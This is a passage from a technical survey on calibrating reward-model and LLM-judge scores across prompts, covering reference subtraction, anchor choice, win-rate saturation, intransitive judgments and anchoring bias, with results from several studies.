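Instead of writing references, a developer can train the reward model to predict the offset from the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because they noticed that RLHF can make a language model overuse one format. In their example, the training data contain academic papers for prompts that ask for a paper and briefs for prompts that ask for a brief. No label compares the two formats, so the reward model may give all the papers a high offset. If it ties this offset to the format rather than the prompt, a paper written in reply to a request for a brief can outscore a proper brief. The language model then learns to write papers whatever the user asks for.

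This is an exception to the rule that offsets don't affect choices within a prompt. An offset cancels only if all responses to the prompt share it, and a response in an unexpected format may have a different one.

Wang and colleagues add a small component that reads only the prompt and outputs a number C(x). For each labeled pair, they add to the usual penalty

η · [(r(x, a) − C(x))² + (r(x, b) − C(x))²],

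where η is a small positive weight. The best C(x) is the midpoint of the two scores. For scores of 3 and 2 it is 2.5, and for scores of 103 and 102 it is 102.5, with the same penalty in both cases. Unlike the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used, this one doesn't pull the scores toward zero. It follows them to whatever level they have, and the developer subtracts C(x) afterward. The penalty also grows with the gap between the two scores, so it discourages large gaps.

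In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and a real advertisement at −3.15. The new reward model scored them at −5.76 and −4.19, correctly ranking the advertisement higher. Subtracting C(x) can't have reversed the order, because it takes the same amount from both scores. The extra penalty must have changed what the reward model learned. Wang and colleagues report that combining the method with existing corrections for length further improved the quality of generated responses.

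The learned offset is no better than reference responses for judging absolute quality. Wang and colleagues assume that different kinds of prompts should have similar average scores once the bias is gone, which is true only if the responses to each kind are similarly good.

### Selecting the best 30 percent

Steadier training does not show whether centered scores are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this directly in *Poolwise* by pooling the responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer's validation data. Each prompt had four responses, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. From the pool of 1,512, the researchers took the 454 responses (30 percent) that each method scored highest and compared the average ratings of these selections. Random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

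For each prompt, two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six reference responses. The researchers then used six reward models to select responses, with and without subtracting the references' average score. The first three reward models in the table were trained on preference pairs, and the other three on ratings of single responses.

| Reward model | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed |
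| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Subtracting the reference score made selection worse for all six reward models, and every 95 percent interval excluded zero, although the order of responses within each prompt did not change. The first Skywork model lost three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Selection also got worse when the researchers kept anywhere from 10 to 70 percent of the responses, and the loss was largest at 10 percent for five of the six models.

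The loss equals the share of the selection that changed, multiplied by the difference in rating between the responses added and those removed. For the first Skywork model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Because of the subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the highest-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the lowest-rated responses.

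A prompt that most language models answer well tends to have good references as well as good candidates. Their high scores partly reflect real quality, and subtraction removes that part along with the arbitrary part. Two of the reward models trained on pairs had the largest losses from subtraction, even though their training does not determine the offsets. Their raw offsets evidently contained useful information about quality, as the correlations with human ratings had already suggested.

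Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much better each selection could have been. Choosing the best number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's order within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points over raw scores. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Some of this apparent gain is noise, because the calculation uses the same ratings that serve as the test and only one annotator rated each response. Even so, far more of the shortfall came from comparing responses across prompts than from ordering them within prompts.

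### Subtracting less

The researchers tested subtracting only part of the references' score, since full subtraction might remove too much. They chose the best fraction on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero, meaning no subtraction, in every case but one, where it was a tenth.

They also fitted a more flexible correction to the human ratings. If m is the average reference score for a prompt, the predicted rating of a response with score r is

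a + b_W · (r − m) + b_B · m.

Setting b_B to zero gives full subtraction, and setting b_B equal to b_W gives the raw score again. Fitting both numbers to the ratings determines how much weight each prompt's level gets. On held-out prompts, this changed the average rating of the selection by −0.011 to +0.018 points compared with raw scores, which is no clear improvement. The correction could only rescale the level that the reward model had assigned to the references, without separate evidence of whether a prompt's references were good.

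### Other tasks and judges

HelpSteer's ratings may reflect annotators' strictness as well as quality. A second test avoids this problem by using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The researchers used six responses to each prompt. Subtracting the score of reference responses lowered the share of selected responses that met the requirements by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model.

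The third test used eight summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured the share of the article's key facts that each summary contained. The average share in the selected summaries fell for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the interval excluded zero for four of those five. For ArmoRM, the average share rose by 0.003, which could easily be chance.

WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on user satisfaction to make its scores comparable across prompts, lost 0.165 points on HelpSteer. The researchers also had two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each response ten times and averaged the ratings. Before subtraction, the responses these models selected had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, similar to those of the reward models' selections. Subtraction lowered these averages by 0.098 and 0.215 points. A judge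 that rates single responses already gives some indication of how good they are, so subtraction has less to correct and can discard more useful information.

### Changing the references

The size of the loss depended on which language model wrote the references. The table gives the smallest and largest loss among the six reward models on HelpSteer.

| References for each prompt | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
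| --- | --- | --- |
| Six from Qwen3-1.7B | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Six from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Six from Phi-3.5-mini | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Twelve, from Qwen and Llama | 0.07 | 0.33 |

None of the three language models' references turned the loss into a gain, though the smallest loss with Phi's references was indistinguishable from zero. Using only Qwen's or only Llama's references, instead of both, changed 9 to 25 percent of the selected responses. The same reward model can therefore prefer quite different responses depending on whose references are used, which has nothing to do with the responses themselves.

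With one reference per prompt, the losses were 0.08 to 0.33 points, and using all twelve references reduced them slightly for five of the six reward models. The remaining loss isn't sampling noise. Length may have contributed to it, since the median length was 145 words for the Qwen references and 169 for the Llama references, but only 60 for the rated responses. Another check subtracted the average score of the other three responses to the same prompt instead of using generated references, and this lowered the average rating by 0.14 to 0.21 points.

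### Training on each prompt's average rating

Subtraction discards whatever a reward model has learned about the level of each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's second experiment instead tried to teach the level, using human ratings. Let e_j be the error for response j, meaning its score minus its rating, and let ē be the average error over a prompt's n responses. The average squared error for the prompt splits into two parts:

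(e_1² + … + e_n²)/n = ((e_1 − ē)² + … + (e_n − ē)²)/n + ē².

The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating. For example, if two responses have ratings of 3 and 1 and scores of 3.5 and 2.5, the errors are 0.5 and 1.5. The mean squared error is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the error in the gap between the scores and 1 from the error in their average.

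The researchers trained three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. The first version used both parts. The second also used both, but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts so that each prompt had the wrong target. The third left out the second part, like the differences-only model described at the start. They trained each version five times at two sizes, and the table gives results for 1,123 new prompts.

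| Average ratings in training | Pairs ordered correctly, 0.6 billion parameters | Rating of selection | Pairs ordered correctly, 1.7 billion parameters | Rating of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 73.4% | 3.30 | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.18 | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| Left out | 74.2% | 3.20 | 76.1% | 3.23 |

At both sizes, the version without average ratings ordered pairs best but selected worse responses than the version with correct averages. The version with correct averages beat the one with shuffled averages by 0.12 points at the smaller size and 0.11 at the larger, and scored higher in every matched pair of runs. This shows that the benefit came from having the right averages, not merely from giving the reward model some target for the level.

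A developer who chose between these versions by their accuracy on pairs would therefore pick the wrong one for filtering data. The same mistake mattered less among nine existing models that the researchers compared. Choosing a model by the quality of its selections rather than its accuracy within prompts improved selections from new prompts by only 0.04 points, and this improvement disappeared when the researchers excluded the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

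### When prompts hardly differ

HelpSteer suits this method because prompts account for about 26 percent of the variation in its ratings, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2. If average quality were the same for every HelpSteer2 prompt, all the variation in a reward model's offsets would be error, and subtracting the score of reference responses should help.

The evidence from HelpSteer2 is mixed. Each of its prompts has two responses, and the researchers subtracted the score of one from the score of the other. The correlation between scores and ratings rose slightly for four of the six reward models. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. Subtracting the score of a single response adds a lot of noise, so this isn't a clean test. The experiments with separately written references covered only HelpSteer, the news summaries and IFEval.

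Training on correct averages still helped when the training data came from HelpSteer2. In tests on HelpSteer, the larger reward model selected responses rated 0.08 points higher than when trained with shuffled averages, 0.06 higher than without averages, and 0.18 higher than with Bradley-Terry training. Correct averages can help even if HelpSteer2's prompts hardly differ, because the average of two ratings also varies with the two responses. If the ratings of single responses vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of pairs have a standard deviation of 0.71. The averages therefore contain information about how good those two responses were.

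In this experiment, the version with correct averages was also more accurate within prompts (68.1 percent, against 66.4 with shuffled averages and 65.0 with no averages), so part of its advantage may come from better ordering. The HelpSteer experiment is better evidence about levels, because the version with the best selections there did not have the best ordering.

A fixed threshold can also transfer poorly between datasets. A threshold on raw scores that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models. Some of this increase may be justified, because HelpSteer2 differs in its response sources, annotators and rating procedure.

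### From better selections to better models

A selection with higher ratings is useful only if it leads to something better, such as a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30 percent of a training pool by raw scores and again by centered scores, then trained a small language model on the preferences in each set. The two sets shared a little under half of their contents. The trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained version, and neither of two AI judges clearly preferred one trained model to the other.

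The test was too weak to show that the choice of scores doesn't matter. Training had barely improved the model in either case. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of the prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent.

A model might also learn more from a decent answer to a hard question than from a higher-rated answer to an easy one. Raw scores favor prompts that language models already answer well, so a developer choosing training data could have a reason to prefer centered scores, which measure how far a response improves on the references. Centered scores still don't measure how good the response is.

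## Comparing each response with fixed references

When a developer subtracts a reference's score from a new response's score, the reward model has scored the two separately. A person or an AI model can instead read them side by side and choose the better one. Each reference then adds a new judgment of the response, whereas subtraction only shifts an existing score. The result is still relative to the reference, so it is still misleading when the references for different prompts differ in quality.

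### From win rates to scores

Suppose a response beats a reference in a share p of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its score relative to the reference is the log odds,

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A win rate of 68 percent gives a score of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies this score by about 174, giving 131 points.

Win rates saturate when the reference is much better or much worse than the response, so even a large change in the score hardly changes the win rate. At a win rate of p, the slope of the win-rate curve is p(1 − p), and the variance of a single comparison's result is also p(1 − p). The information from one comparison about the score is the squared slope divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p). With n comparisons, the standard error of the score is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

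| Win rate | Score | Win rate if the response were 0.5 better | Information per comparison | Standard error with 100 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 62.2% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 93.7% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.4% | 0.0099 | 1.01 |

Each comparison carries less information when the win rate is far from 50 percent. To measure the score as precisely as at 50 percent, a developer would need 2.8 times as many comparisons at 90 percent and 25 times as many at 99 percent. The same multiples apply at 10 and 1 percent, where the reference is much better than the response. If a response with a 99 percent win rate is compared 100 times, there is also a 37 percent chance that it wins every time, which would make its estimated score infinite.

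### Choosing the anchor

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rank language models by comparing each model's answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor affects the ranking. Each of five AI judges compared the answers of every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

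They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the middling model Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor, with a τ of 0.957, or 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The strongest model, o3, gave a τ of 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. It was the worst anchor for all five judges. Weak models were poor anchors too. In a smaller test on AlpacaEval, the older Falcon 40B gave a τ of 0.600, while the two best anchors gave 0.964.

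The next table shows τ between each judge's rankings and a ranking based on human votes from Arena.

| Judge | All pairs compared | Best anchor | Worst anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 |

When the judges compared all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.181. For a given judge, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.181 to 0.305. Comparing these ranges slightly exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the extremes of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than the extremes of five judges. The standard deviations are closer, at about 0.07 for judges and 0.04 to 0.07 for anchors. Luck is probably also part of the reason the best of 22 anchors agreed with people more than the full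 set of comparisons did.

Saturation explains why o3 was a poor anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. If a share p of the models beat the anchor on a prompt and the judge records only wins and losses, two randomly chosen models get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50 percent when half the models beat the anchor, 18 percent when 90 percent do, and 2 percent when 99 percent do. The study's judges also recorded whether a win was slight or clear, which made more prompts informative. The share of informative prompts was 45.5 percent with o3 as the anchor and 61.1 percent with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

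These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55 percent of the informative prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the benchmark needs

N = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²,

or 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the informative share gives about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. If the better model wins on 60 percent of the informative prompts, about 250 and 340 are enough. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for an average anchor from 1,143 to 930 prompts when the model wins on 55 percent.

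The results agree with the survey advice to place vignettes close to respondents' own levels. A small trial is useful here too, since the informative shares estimated from only 10 prompts and at least three models correlated above 0.86 with those from the full data. Which anchor is middling depends on the models being compared, so a developer comparing only strong models would need a strong anchor. If the aim is to separate acceptable from unacceptable answers, a reference is probably best placed near that boundary, even if most responses are well above it.

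### One anchor for each prompt

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested anchors for selecting individual responses from many prompts, which requires a common scale. Three AI judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts in several formats. In one, they rated each response from 0 to 100. In another, they compared each response with an anchor response to the same prompt, on a scale from −2 (clear loss) to 2 (clear win). The anchor was an upper-middle response according to GPT-4's ratings.

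The table shows how well each format agreed with GPT-4's ratings. The columns for single prompts use Kendall's τ, and those for all responses together use Spearman's rank correlation.

| Judge | Single prompts, 0–100 rating | Single prompts, anchor | All responses, 0–100 rating | All responses, anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.384 | 0.315 | 0.722 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.398 | 0.308 | 0.708 | 0.397 |
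| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.297 | 0.086 | 0.532 | 0.207 |

For DeepSeek and Qwen, the anchor lowered agreement moderately within prompts and much more across prompts. We would expect this if the anchors' quality varied from prompt to prompt. Comparisons of an anchor with itself, which should always tie, made up 26 percent of the total. The test favors the 0–100 format because the GPT-4 scores used as the standard are also ratings.

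The order in which a judge sees the two responses also affected the verdicts. Each judge compared 500 responses with their anchors in both orders to measure this effect. Let q be the judge's average preference for the new response and b its bias toward whichever response comes first. If positive verdicts favor the first response, the average verdict is q + b when the new response comes first and −q + b when it comes second. The mean of these two averages is b, and subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives q.

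The position bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favored the second position, and 0.89 for Nemotron, which favored the first. When the two responses were identical, Nemotron called a tie only 42 percent of the time. A constant bias would leave the ranking of responses unchanged but move the zero point, so a response as good as the anchor would look better or worse than the anchor. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes such a bias, but the main experiment always showed the new response first.

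When Gondara and colleagues trained small language models on responses chosen using DeepSeek's scores, no format reliably produced better models than another. Their test could detect differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate, so smaller differences are possible.

### Intransitive judgments

Scoring responses against one reference assumes that judgments are transitive. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time, the scores depend entirely on which response serves as the reference.

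| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| C | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Each response comes first in one row and last in another, and more labels would not change this.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often LLM judges have intransitive preferences on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0 percent of prompts when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 percent regardless of how much the models differed. Position bias caused some of this intransitivity, but GPT-4 Turbo also made intransitive choices on prompts where the order of the responses didn't affect its preferences. Both judges are now old, and stronger ones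 may be more consistent.

After averaging over all prompts and both orders, the researchers found no cycles among the 20 models, but the sizes of the gaps were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have equal scores when GPT-4o is the reference, but they score 0.94 and 0.75 respectively when Claude 3 Opus is the reference.

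Small inconsistencies like this can reorder closely matched models. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20 percent had the same rank every time. That is a strict standard, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Arena's from 0.950 to 0.964 after adjustment for length.

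These findings complicate the advice to use middling anchors. References close in quality to the responses give the most information per comparison, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, intransitive choices were also most common among similar models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept this because they expect individual cycles to matter less when averaged over hundreds of prompts. A developer scoring one response to one prompt cannot average over prompts, which is a reason to compare the response with several references.

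### Counting wins over several anchors

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses several references to produce a reward for training. Its method, ranking-based reward construction, is for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better of two responses. Developers have often used the probability that the model assigns to its choice as the reward, but the choice is usually settled by the time the model has written out its reasoning. In a related model that judged single responses, 88 percent of these probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they gave little information about how good a response was.

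The version of the method with anchors has four steps:

1. Before training, a fixed language model writes eight anchor responses to each prompt.
2. During training, the model being trained writes eight new responses to the prompt.
3. The reward model compares each new response with each anchor, in random order. It can also judge each pair eight times and take the majority verdict.
4. Each new response earns a reward of 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

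A response that beats five anchors therefore gets 0.5. Fu and colleagues' bounded reward is similar, but it averages win probabilities calculated from scores instead of counting wins in direct comparisons.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The first two columns of results show win rates against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the last column shows accuracy on math problems.

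| Reward in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins over the other new responses | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Wins over eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Wins over eight anchors, with voting | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

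Counting wins over anchors did better than using a probability, but the probability baseline differs in several ways at once. It uses a single reference, which comes from the model being trained and so changes during training, and it makes far fewer comparisons. When the researchers gave a baseline of this kind as many comparisons as the anchor method, using smaller reward models, it reached 32.8 percent on AlpacaEval, below the 35.8 percent from anchors without voting. Counting wins over anchors also had a small advantage over comparing the new responses with one another, but this could be chance, because with 805 prompts each AlpacaEval result has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

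Comparing responses with anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing them with one another only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as responses. Wang and colleagues present anchors as requiring fewer comparisons for large groups of responses, but with eight responses and eight anchors, each prompt requires 64 comparisons instead of 28. Most of the improvement came with the first 8 to 16 anchors, and performance flattened or fell slightly by 256, perhaps because many of the anchors were nearly the same.

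Using a fixed model to write the anchors keeps the reward stable. If the model being trained wrote the anchors, they would improve along with it, and the same response would earn less reward later in training. But fixed anchors can become too easy to beat as the model improves. Suppose a response has the same chance of beating each of eight anchors, independently. It beats all eight 0.4 percent of the time if that chance is 50 percent, 43 percent if it is 90 percent, and 92 percent if it is 99 percent. All responses that beat every anchor earn the same reward, so training can no longer favor the best of them.

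GRPO compares rewards only within a prompt, so the experiments don't show whether win counts are comparable across prompts.

### Rating with a reference answer in view

A judge can also use a reference as a guide when rating a response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with rating the response alone. In both cases, an AI judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the ratings to train a seven-billion-parameter language model on health questions. With a reference, the judge also saw a high-quality answer to the same question and was told to treat it as a benchmark.

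The trained models then answered 1,000 new questions from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. The model trained on direct ratings scored 23.9 percent, and the one trained on ratings with a reference scored 31.7 percent.

The reference may have helped by anchoring the scale, but the judge could also learn from it what a good answer contains. Another result suggests that this information matters. When an AI wrote a rubric for each question and the judge rated responses against it, the trained model scored 35.9 percent if the AI had seen the reference answer and 32.0 percent if it had not. The judges that Guerra and colleagues tested also did better when they could see the correct answer. The added information helps developers who want accurate rewards, but it makes the improvement weak evidence that the ratings share a common scale. Training also used GRPO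 again, which prompt offsets don't affect.

### When context changes the judgment

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* warns that a judge may rate the same response differently depending on which other examples it has seen. A reference meant to help measure a response's quality could therefore change the rating. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, where they showed AI judges a score from a supposed earlier evaluation.

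Eight models repeatedly rated 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, producing about 185,000 valid ratings. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In another, it also described the answer as a revision and gave the attempt number and previous score. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

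Ratings fell for seven of the eight judges. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. With a passing score of 4, the share of passing ratings fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw an earlier score, and whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summarization task, its rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. A warning to ignore the earlier score removed this relationship, but the overall drop remained, at 0.46 points compared with 0.43 without the warning.

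Warnings worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 219 human-labeled messages, showing it a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not it saw the wrong label.

These results apply only partly to reference responses. The judges in the study rated each answer without another response to compare it with. They were told that the earlier score was for a previous version of the same answer, which gave them a reason to expect problems. All the scores were below the passing mark, and the notes about revisions and attempts may have caused some of the drop. The findings are most relevant when a developer shows the judge a reference with its score. A reference without a score gives the judge no number to copy and could even push ratings in the opposite direction, since a strong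 reference might make an average response look worse, like the contrast effects that Eckman and colleagues describe in human labeling.

When a judge rates a response with a reference in view, the quality of the reference can shift the rating. This can create a new prompt offset. For example, an excellent reference might lower the ratings of all the legal answers, while a poor one might raise those of all the recipes. If the judge only chooses between the response and the reference, there is no rating to shift. Developers could measure the effect by having the judge rate the same responses with a strong reference, with a weak one and with none.
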